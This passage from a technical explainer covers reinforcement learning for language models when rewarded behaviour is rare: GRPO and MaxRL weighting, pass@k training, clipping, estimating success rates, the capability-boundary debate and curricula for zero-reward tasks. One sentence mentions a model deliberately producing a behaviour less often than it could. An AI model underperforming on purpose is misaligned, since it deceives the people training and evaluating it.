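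A lone success may also be false. With $p$ at 0.001, a grader that wrongly passes one reply in a thousand produces as many false successes as real ones, and GRPO gives both the same advantage of 3.9. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, describe a related problem with multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick the right option without reasoning. They gave every success the same weight regardless of how the rest of its group did, and scaled the penalty on failures to match. With this change, a model with half a billion parameters averaged 43.1 on four benchmarks with few possible answers, compared with 38.5 under GRPO. On four benchmarks with open answers, both methods averaged about 30. Equal weighting is reasonable when lucky guesses are common, but it also removes the extra weight that GRPO would give a real but rare success.

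### How objectives weight a rare success

For a binary reward, several objectives give an expected update of the form $w(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$ and differ only in the weight $w(p)$. For expected reward, the weight is 1. For GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, it is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For maximum likelihood, which raises the average of $\log p$ instead of the average of $p$, it is $1/p$. Since $\nabla_\theta p$ contains a factor $p$, expected reward keeps this factor, GRPO changes it to about $\sqrt p$ when $p$ is small, and maximum likelihood cancels it.

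These weights hold for very large groups. When $p$ is 0.001 or 0.00001, a small group almost never contains more than one success, and a single success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ in both cases. As $p$ falls, the weight therefore levels off at about 3.9 for 16 rollouts, although the formula gives 32 at $p = 0.001$ and 316 at $p = 0.00001$. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that whenever $p$ is below $1/G$, a successful reply gets a smaller advantage on average than it would if the advantage were calculated from the true $p$. Even at $p = 0.05$, a prompt with 8 rollouts gets 54% of the large-group update, and it would need 69 rollouts to get 95%, by Bay and Yearick's calculation.

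Larger groups raise the limit. Splitting the same 2,048 rollouts into 32 groups of 64 gives a lone success an advantage of 7.9 and about twice the effect on the step, but the batch then covers only a quarter as many prompts.

Even the limited extra weight can matter. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own logit as in the one-logit model, with starting probabilities taken from Big-Math and 8 rollouts per step. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. DAPO was fastest but used 3.5 times as many rollouts. Because the prompts shared no weights, training on one prompt could not undo what had been gained from a success on another.

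### Averaging over the successes only

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gets closer to the $1/p$ weight with a small change to the estimator. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the successful replies and divides by the number of rollouts, $N$. The new method, MaxRL, divides by the number of successes, $K$:

$$\hat g = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } K \ge 1,\\[1.2em] 0 & \text{if } K = 0.\end{cases}$$

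If a group contains any successes, they are a random sample of the model's successful replies, so their average gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log p$ in expectation. A group contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The expected update is therefore

$$\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log p,$$

which is the gradient that demonstrations drawn from the model's own successes would give, multiplied by the chance of seeing a success at all. At $p = 0.001$ with 16 rollouts, that is 1.6% of the demonstration gradient.

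Tajwar and colleagues arrive at the same estimator by expanding the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ rollouts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives ordinary expected reward, apart from a constant. The estimator above follows the gradient of the first $N$ terms exactly, so drawing more rollouts brings the objective closer to maximum likelihood, whereas with REINFORCE it only reduces the noise.

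In practice, the method subtracts the group's mean reward and divides the result by that mean, so a lone success in 16 samples gets an advantage of 15 and each failure gets −1. It also skips groups with no success. Together, these steps remove one term from the sum, so the weight levels off at 15.

| $p$ | Expected reward | GRPO, very large group | GRPO, 16 rollouts | Maximum likelihood | MaxRL, 16 rollouts |
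|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 100 | 14.0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 31.6 | 3.9 | 1,000 | 14.9 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 316 | 3.9 | 100,000 | 15.0 |

With 16 rollouts, MaxRL gives a rare success about four times the weight that GRPO does. But below about $p = 0.01$, neither weight grows much more as $p$ falls, so the expected update again shrinks in proportion to $p$.

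The clearest test used image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is available for comparison. Tajwar and colleagues trained a network from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so it started with about a 0.1% chance of naming the right one. With REINFORCE, the network's probability of a correct answer was still below 0.3% after 1,500 steps. GRPO improved with more rollouts but stayed behind MaxRL, which came close to ordinary supervised training once it had 1,024 or more rollouts per image. At $p = 0.001$, 1,024 rollouts include at least one success 64% of the time, compared with less than 2% for 16 rollouts.

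In another experiment, a small transformer with 3 million parameters learned to find paths through mazes. After 9,000 steps, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat RLOO with 128. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE in which each rollout's baseline comes from the other rollouts. In a longer comparison with 128 rollouts for every method, the MaxRL-trained model solved 84% of test mazes on a single try, and the GRPO-trained model solved 40%. With 256 tries per maze, these figures rose to 94% and 43%, so the GRPO-trained model gained very little from trying again.

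The gains on language models were smaller. Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 256 prompts and 16 rollouts per step for 1,000 steps. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's single-try accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. The difference was larger with repeated sampling, where the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's chance of producing at least one correct solution. They also solved more of the training problems at least once during training. This matters for a rare behaviour because a problem produces an update only if at least one of its rollouts is correct.

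### Rewarding the best of several

A trainer can also optimise pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts succeeds. If a single rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the gradient of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla_\theta p$. The weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is about $k$ when success is rare and falls towards zero as the model succeeds more often.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) estimates this gradient from $n$ rollouts, where $n$ can be larger than $k$. The version used for training considers every set of $k$ rollouts and credits each rollout with the difference it makes to a set's best reward, averaged over all the sets. Take 16 rollouts and $k = 8$. A lone success belongs to half of the sets and is the only success in each of them, so it gets a credit of 0.5. If two rollouts succeed, each gets 0.27, because neither makes a difference in the sets that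 contain both. If eight succeed, each gets less than 0.001. This pushes the model to solve a problem at least occasionally before it learns to solve it reliably.

The most striking results came from the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, where ordinary training ($k = 1$) stalled. Over the entire run, the model Gemma2-9B found a correct solution to only 12% of the training puzzles with $k = 1$, compared with 84% with $k = 8$. Its single-try accuracy on test puzzles was 2% after ordinary training and 27% after training with $k = 8$, so the emphasis on groups also helped individual attempts. Llama-3.1-8B improved by a similar amount.

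On tasks where ordinary training already worked, a larger $k$ somewhat reduced single-try accuracy. Gemma2-9B's single-try score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 22.2% to 20.7%, while its chance of solving a problem within 16 tries rose from 42.6% to 48.4%. Walder and Karkhanis avoided this drop by training with $k = 8$ for 1,500 steps and then switching to $k = 1$. In Tajwar and colleagues' maze comparison, pass@k training with $k = 16$ solved 75% of mazes on a single try, well above GRPO but below MaxRL.

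Neither method helps when no rollout succeeds. MaxRL sets the update to zero when $K = 0$, and under pass@k training the best reward in every set is 0, so every credit is 0. Both methods make better use of successes the model has already found. The ordinary training run on ARC-AGI-1 found some successes, and the ImageNet network had a 0.1% chance of success from the start. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and in the maze experiment they first trained the model on correct paths for 1,500 steps so that it would sometimes succeed.

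### The probability ratio and clipping

Many trainers take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts before they sample the next. After the first step, the model has changed and no longer matches the one that produced the batch. GRPO therefore computes a probability ratio $\rho$ for each token, the token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The ratio starts at 1. For a token with advantage $A$, GRPO maximises

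$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clip replaces a value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$. A token in a successful reply keeps pushing its own probability up until the ratio reaches 1.2. Above that, the expression stays at $1.2A$ however large $\rho$ becomes, so the token's gradient is zero. For a token in a failed reply, the push downwards stops when the ratio falls below 0.8. When the trainer samples a new batch, all ratios start again from 1.

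Clipping limits the ratio and leaves the advantage alone, so a lone success keeps its 3.9. But it does limit how fast a rare behaviour can grow. Suppose that a single token decides whether the model asks or guesses. Its probability can then rise by a factor of 1.2 per round, from 0.001 to 0.0012 and so on, and reaching one half takes

$$\frac{\ln(0.5/0.001)}{\ln 1.2} \approx 34$$

rounds. From 0.00001 it would take about 59. The ceiling is relative to the current probability, so making the behaviour a hundred times rarer adds only about 25 rounds. Under expected reward with exact gradients, the same change multiplies the training time by about a hundred. Clipping slows a rare behaviour down, but it does not make the update vanish as $p$ shrinks.

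The figure of 34 holds only if every round contains a success and the gradient steps are large enough to reach the ceiling. At $p = 0.001$, though, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success on only about one visit in 63. Unless successes on other prompts also raise $p$ on this one, waiting for successes will delay training far more than clipping can.

In other ways the figure is too conservative. GRPO clips each token separately, so if three tokens all have to become more likely, each can rise by 20% and their joint probability by 73%. Clipping also doesn't strictly enforce the ceiling. Once a token's probability ratio reaches the ceiling, that token's own term stops raising it, but one large step can overshoot the ceiling, and updates from other tokens can raise the ratio further because they change the same weights. Clipping has no effect when trainers take a single gradient step per batch,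 as Tajwar and colleagues did, because every ratio is still 1 when they compute the gradient.

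## Measuring whether the starting model ever does it

The calculations so far used a known $p$, but a trainer has to estimate it by sampling replies from the starting model and counting the successes. Sampling a thousand replies takes little compute compared with a training run, and the trainer can tell from the count whether to expect dozens of successes per step or hardly any.

### Defining and counting the behaviour

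Counting the behaviour requires a rule that a checker can apply to every reply. "Asks a question" is too loose for the laptop request, because a list of laptops that ends with "Would you like more options?" would pass. A better rule is that the reply asks about the budget or intended use and recommends nothing. A program can apply some rules, and a second language model can apply the rest.

Either kind of checker makes mistakes, and when the behaviour is rare, many of the hits may be false. The trainer can read them all because there are so few. Testing the checker on hand-written replies that do ask also helps, since a checker that rejects those will give a count of zero for any model.

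The samples should use the same prompts, template, sampling filters and temperature as the training run. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low temperature makes likely tokens even likelier. Suppose one token decides between asking and guessing, and the model asks 1% of the time at temperature 1. At 0.6, a common setting for evaluation, it asks only 0.05% of the time. Many evaluations also use top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. Guessing already has a probability of at least 99%, so the token for asking would be discarded, and the trainer would measure a rate of zero for a behaviour that would appear in about one in a hundred replies during training.

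*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) estimates success rates by grading several answers to each prompt and averaging the grades. The average is an unbiased estimate only for the frozen model that produced the answers, so a trainer has to measure again after training changes the weights.

An average over prompts can also be misleading. A model that asks in 1% of its replies might always ask on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others. GRPO would then learn nothing, because all the replies in each group would get the same reward. It is therefore better to draw several replies for each of a few hundred prompts and keep a separate count for each prompt.

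The result also needs a confidence interval. With 3 hits in 1,000 independent replies, the estimate is 0.3%, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. The interval contains every value of $p$ for which 3 or more hits and 3 or fewer hits each have at least a 2.5% chance. At the rates in this interval, a step of 2,048 rollouts would produce between about 1 and 18 successes on average.

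### What zero hits rule out

If the behaviour has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent replies contain no hit is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still compatible with seeing nothing:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero hits in 128 replies therefore bounds $p$ at about 2.3% with 95% confidence, and zero in 1,000 bounds it at 0.3%.

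When every observation is zero, standard software often gives a misleading confidence interval. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that an ordinary bootstrap or Student interval collapses to [0, 0] in this case. The bootstrap, for example, estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, and resampling a thousand zeros yields only zeros. A trainer who trusts that interval would conclude that the behaviour is impossible.

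Zero successes in 1,000 replies is compatible with a success rate $p$ of 0.002, which would give about 160 successes in a run of 80,000 rollouts. To show that a run of $N$ rollouts would produce less than one success on average, the trainer would have to bound $p$ at $1/N$, which takes about $3N$ samples, three times as many as the run itself. Fewer samples are enough to predict the early steps. If 6,000 replies contain no successes, early steps of 2,048 rollouts each will probably average no more than one success.

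The bound applies only to the prompts in the sample. A thousand replies to ten prompts bound the average $p$ on those ten, but $p$ may be different on other prompts.

Counting stops being useful at very low probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when a probability is far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, the sample average is almost always 0, so it cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct sampling as infeasible for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Both papers study estimators that need less compute, but they estimate how often a random input makes a model produce one particular output. Estimating the probability of a behaviour with thousands of possible wordings is a different problem.

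### Pass@k from one set of samples

Researchers often report pass@k instead of $p$. Drawing exactly $k$ replies to a prompt gives a very noisy estimate, since the result is either 0 or 1. The standard estimator draws a larger number $n$, counts the successes $c$, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ replies that contain no success. If two of ten replies ask a question and $k$ is 3, then 56 of the 120 possible sets contain neither of those two, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%.

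Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 49%, but estimates made this way are too low on average. The curve flattens as $p$ rises, so an overestimate of $p$ raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

If no samples succeed, the estimator returns 0 for every $k$ up to $n$. By the same bound as before, a problem that a model fails in all 256 tries may still have a $p$ of up to 1.2%.

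### The probability of a demonstration

A trainer who already has a demonstration can compute the probability that the model produces it without sampling. One pass through the model gives the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and adding up the logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole demonstration. This works even when the probability is as low as $10^{-30}$.

The probability of one demonstration is only a lower bound on $p$, because $p$ includes every wording of the question. For example, "What is your budget, and what will you use it for?" has about 13 tokens. If each has a probability of 0.3, the sentence has a probability of about one in six million. The model might still ask in 3% of its replies, using other wordings such as "What's your price range?" Adding the probabilities of several different demonstrations raises the bound, but usually leaves it far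 too low.

The individual token probabilities are more informative than their product. If "What" has a probability of 0.0002 as the first word and every later token has 0.5 or more, the model can complete the question but almost never starts one. If the probabilities are low throughout, the demonstration may be in an unfamiliar style, and the trainer learns little about how often the model produces such a question in its own words.

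Researchers often summarise these numbers as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A low perplexity means that the text is fairly predictable to the model. But because perplexity is based on an average, it can stay low even when the model is very unlikely to produce one essential token. In a reply of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4% compared with a token with a probability of 1.

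### Checking and backtracking in Countdown

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied how a starting model's habits affect reinforcement learning. They trained two base models (models fresh from pretraining) of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For instance, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with $(30-25+3)\times 4$.

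Both models trained for 250 steps with four rollouts per puzzle, using PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a correctly formatted reply earned 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. Qwen improved sharply from about step 30, as its replies grew longer. It finished at about 60%, and Llama finished at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the replies: checking a result, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, counted how often each habit occurred in each reply. Before training, Qwen showed all four substantially more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times Qwen's size and seldom backtracked. Checking and backtracking became more common in Qwen as its score rose, while the small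 Llama showed little of either throughout the run.

These counts are averages per reply, so one reply with ten checks counts as much as ten replies with one check each, and the averages don't estimate $p$. The reward also went to correct answers, so a habit could be reinforced directly only if the replies containing it scored better than average. If a model often backtracked but never reached the target afterwards, these rewards would not reinforce backtracking. For a habit that is only a means to an end, the trainer should also count how often it occurs in successful replies.

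A difference between two model families could have many causes, so Gandhi and colleagues changed the habits directly. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show chosen habits, a step they called priming. All five main datasets contained backtracking, alone or with other habits. Llama now improved at least as much as Qwen had. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

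Two control datasets contained no habits. One had empty reasoning, and the other had filler text as long as the real solutions. Llama scored only about 30–35% after priming on either, so extra length alone did not help.

In another version, every example showed the right habits but had the wrong final answer. After reinforcement learning, Llama did just as well as it had when trained on correct examples first. This makes sense if the examples only made the habits common enough to sample. Reinforcement learning could then favour the replies in which backtracking led to the right answer.

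Gandhi and colleagues also tried a less specific remedy, continuing Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web text rich in the four habits. Llama again matched Qwen. It improved little when they used an equal amount of text with few of the habits.

The priming results are strong evidence that the habits caused the improvement, at least in this puzzle and in models of this size. Countdown rewards trial and error unusually directly, so other tasks may depend on other habits. Llama's habits were rare but present, so a run much longer than 250 steps might have strengthened them without any examples.

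### Does training go beyond the base model?

Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers, can teach a model to solve problems that its base model could not. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that it mostly does not. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual problems, with up to 1,024 tries per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew.

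One experiment tracked Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, with another 821 held back for testing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Step | Training set, 1 try | Training set, 256 tries | Test set, 1 try | Test set, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
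| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-try accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell slightly. With 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, the run drew about 230 rollouts per training problem. The base model's 67.2% is therefore roughly the share of problems that could have produced a success during the run if the model had not changed.

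Individual problems show the same pattern. Of the 30 problems in the AIME24 competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, and missed four that the starting model had solved. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on long solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of tries.

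Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score when it gets hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer was reached by sound reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

Their claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model has weaker support. It rests partly on a perplexity test in which the trained model's solutions were as predictable to the base model as its own most typical ones. But this test covered only two problems, and perplexity can hide a single rare but decisive token. The totals also give only the net change, so they would not reveal new solutions if losses outnumbered them.

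#### Solutions gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted the gains and losses from training separately. They gave each model thousands of tries per problem, up to 8,192 in mathematics and 16,384 on some logic puzzles. They sorted the problems by whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither had found a correct answer.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
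|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains in every model. On AIME24, the base model for an earlier ProRL model solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 tries, while the trained model solved 83.3%.

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a problem has a $p$ of 1 in 8,192 both before and after training, and the model gets 8,192 tries each time, the problem will count as gained 23% of the time and as lost 23% of the time. Chance cannot explain why losses outnumber gains by more than three to one in ProRL, but it could account for many of the 48 gains.

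Wu and colleagues traced the genuine gains to two sources. In some tasks, the base model could already produce the pieces of a solution, and training made it combine them correctly more often. In others, such as a dice puzzle, the base model had part of the ability but failed to put its answer in the required format, and training fixed the format.

They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same dataset. Over six mathematics benchmarks with 256 tries per problem, fine-tuning gained 101 problems and lost 50. DAPO, the GRPO variant that resamples groups whose answers all receive the same reward, gained 48 and lost 112. This is probably the most useful result in the dispute for a trainer deciding whether to pay for demonstrations, although it covers only one base model.

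The main weakness of the larger comparison is its choice of starting models. ProRL started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on solutions from its stronger R1 model, so demonstrations had supplied many abilities before the measurement began, leaving less to gain. The result for OLMo-2-1B is consistent with this, since its base solved only 56% of the mathematics problems and it gained far more than the others. But a vision-language model with a similar share of unsolved problems gained only three.

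#### Shrinkage before expansion

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, proposed that both sides are right about different stages of training. They attribute this to the softmax competition, in which a common, fairly good reply at first gains probability faster than a rarer, better one. Once the bad replies have almost disappeared, the fairly good reply scores below average whenever the better one is also sampled, and training starts to move probability to the better reply.

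In their simulation with three actions, two samples per step were enough to produce both stages. However, the theory treats a reply as a single token, and the second stage begins only if the model still occasionally samples the best reply. If $p$ is small enough, the second stage may not begin within any real run.

Yao and colleagues suggested updating only on replies that score below average, to make longer training safer. Within 256 tries, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 14 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems before training, 14 after ordinary GRPO, and 20 after the modified version. On a broader set of academic questions, ordinary GRPO lowered the share solved within 256 tries from 100% to 90.6%, while the modified version kept it at 100%.

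These experiments compare finished models, so they show that the choice of update affects coverage, but not that a single run loses solutions and later gains new ones. In a run that Wu and colleagues tracked over 300 steps, losses grew and gains shrank. On one olympiad benchmark, the trained model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 steps, and by the end it had gained only 5 and lost 61. The data can't rule out that 300 steps is too short to reach the second stage of the two-stage account.

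#### Replies from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 is a poor test of whether a model has learned anything new. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, $p$ is about 1/8, and success within 256 tries is already practically certain. Further updates on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but they can narrow the model's range of solutions and lower pass@256 on other problems. In their run, 15 more epochs raised single-try accuracy on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

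They then updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would make no update in this case because it subtracts the group's mean score, which leaves zero for every reply. But they score a failure as −1, so a method that doesn't subtract the mean can still make the failed replies less likely and other replies more likely.

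During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times also became solvable, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. This is good evidence against the claim that training adds nothing, but weaker evidence that training can teach behaviour the base model never produces, because 256 failures are compatible with a $p$ of 1%.

A model can also learn to solve a long problem by practising its steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five independent steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. Training that raises the success rate on each step to 70% raises this probability to $0.7^5$, or about 17%, even if the training never included a complete problem.

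They tested this with invented algebraic systems, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. They trained the models with GRPO on single operations only and tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. The success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability because they treat a problem as beyond the model if it fails 128 times in 128 tries. But with a 0.24% chance of success per try, the model would have a 91% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 tries. Whether the ability is new therefore depends on how many tries the definition allows. Their practical point still holds, since reinforcing frequent successes on the parts of a task can make a rare success on the whole task common. An assistant that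 learns to notice a missing budget in one task and to word questions in another might begin to ask about budget when a user wants a laptop.

Other work supports each side. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's output distribution without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that an ordered curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the final score together with the problems that the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves. It also warns that estimates from base-model rollouts are noisy, and that adding solutions the base model lacks still requires something extra, such as demonstrations, a curriculum or search.

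The evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more frequent, and that the real gains often come from combining existing skills. But a solution can count as existing and still be too rare for a training run to sample. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a test with 1,024 tries will usually count it as solvable. Chen and colleagues drew only 160 rollouts per problem over 20 epochs, which would give a 15% chance of seeing a success on such a problem. Comparing $p$, the base model's success rate per try, with the number of rollouts in the planned run is therefore more useful than asking whether the model can succeed eventually.

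### The same model under another prompt

A model that rarely produces a behaviour under the training prompt may still be capable of it. Su and Cardie's models rarely asked for clarification by default but could often recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for one. In the dice puzzle, an incorrect answer format hid part of what the base model could do. A model might also deliberately produce a behaviour less often than it could, a possibility that *Exploration Hacking* examines.

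The training prompt is still the right one for predicting what reinforcement learning will do, because the rollouts will come from it. For a related reason, Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of their base models' prompts, so that the base and trained models were tested under the same conditions. But before buying demonstrations, a trainer should repeat the count with an added instruction such as "ask if anything is missing", and again with two or three examples in the prompt. If asking rises from 0.1% to 40%, the model can write its own demonstrations. If it stays near zero, the trainer should check the format rules and read some replies before concluding that the demonstrations have to come from elsewhere.

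## Getting a first success without demonstrations

When every rollout fails and there are no demonstrations, the trainer has to make some rewarded reply common enough to sample. Drawing more rollouts helps only if the success probability $p$ is not too small. At $p = 0.00001$, ten times as many rollouts per step would shorten the wait for a success from about 49 steps to about five, but each step would take ten times the compute. At one in a billion, no practical number of rollouts is enough. Raising the sampling temperature takes less compute. A one-token choice that the model makes once in 10,000 replies at temperature 1 becomes more than 20 times as common at 1.5. But every other token becomes more random too, so long replies tend to become incoherent. Reweighted objectives such as MaxRL don't help, because they need a success to reweight.

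Two other options change what earns a reward. The trainer can add easier tasks that the model sometimes solves, which requires a series of tasks of increasing difficulty, or give partial credit, which requires a grader that can recognise partial progress. Both add information that the original reward lacks. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that with outcome rewards alone, any algorithm may in the worst case need exponentially many graded replies to improve much on its base model.

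### Four methods that stayed at zero

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) compares several remedies on a puzzle whose difficulty is easy to adjust. The puzzle uses a star graph, which has a centre node with several branches. The prompt lists the graph's edges and names the end of one branch, and the model has to output the path from the centre to that end. The hard version has ten branches and ten nodes per path (10×10). Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved this version before training, and its success rate stayed at zero after training with each of four methods.

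Dr. GRPO was bound to fail because it makes no update when every attempt in a group fails. The other three methods were more promising because they were designed to get more out of sparse rewards.

VinePPO gives each reasoning step its own advantage. It has the current model finish the reply three times from just before the step and three times from just after it. If more continuations succeed from after the step than from before it, the step gets a positive advantage. Here no continuation succeeded, so every advantage was zero.

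Progress Rewards works similarly, but a separate policy, the prover, writes the continuations. The default prover takes the best of four tries by the starting model, so it failed too. Prakash and Buvanesh then trained two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave non-zero advantages to about 50% and 60% of steps, but the model still solved nothing. Its replies often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the model being trained. A prover may be able to finish from a point where the model can't, and rewarding the model for reaching that point doesn't help it get any further.

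Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards at least one success in $N$ tries, much as pass@k training does, but it also pushes down failed replies. If a fraction $f$ of replies fails, the weight on that push is

$$\frac{N(1-f^{N-1})}{1-f^N},$$

which approaches $N-1$ as $f$ approaches 1. Prakash and Buvanesh used $N = 8$ and capped the weight at 3. This method does update on a group of failures, but a push away from a wrong path does not point towards the right one. Even on 5×5 graphs, which Dr. GRPO can learn, the replies grew longer and turned into repetition. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero. Chen, Zheng and colleagues did get useful results in mathematics from updates on failures alone, probably because their model was much closer to solving those problems.

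Faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures on the hard graphs, because all four methods learned 3×3 graphs, where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time. VinePPO also needed fewer iterations there than Dr. GRPO. Prakash and Buvanesh ran the two step-by-step methods about five times longer on the hard graphs, and they still had no success.

### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded when they changed the training data instead of the algorithm. They mixed the hard 10×10 graphs with an equal number of 5×5 graphs, and a model trained with Dr. GRPO learned to solve both. A model trained only on 5×5 graphs still solved about 65% of the 10×10 graphs. Training on the easier task had therefore raised $p$ on the hard one from about zero to a level where reinforcement learning works well, without a single reward on a hard graph.

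Other easy graphs did not help, because the model could solve them by a method that fails on large graphs.

| Graphs added to the 10×10 set | What the model learned to do | Solved 10×10? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches, 5 nodes per path | Search several branches to their ends | Yes |
| 2 branches, 5 nodes per path | Try two branches, then commit to an answer | No |
| 5 branches, 2 nodes per path | Look up the target in the edge list, without backtracking | No |
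| All three kinds | Solve every kind in the mixture | Yes |

In both failed mixtures, the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half.

The explanation for the two-branch graphs is probably incomplete. A model that correctly followed two of ten branches would find the target in a fifth of its attempts, giving Dr. GRPO many successes to reinforce. Presumably the model also made mistakes on the longer paths.

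Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding every easier version available, since it is hard to predict which one will transfer. Their evidence comes from one puzzle and one small model. The benefit looks smaller in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), which compared chains of related easy, medium and hard coding problems with unrelated problems of the same difficulty. The chains helped on medium and hard problems, but the overall differences were marginal. Easy problems can also do harm. *POPE* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the model sharpens on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

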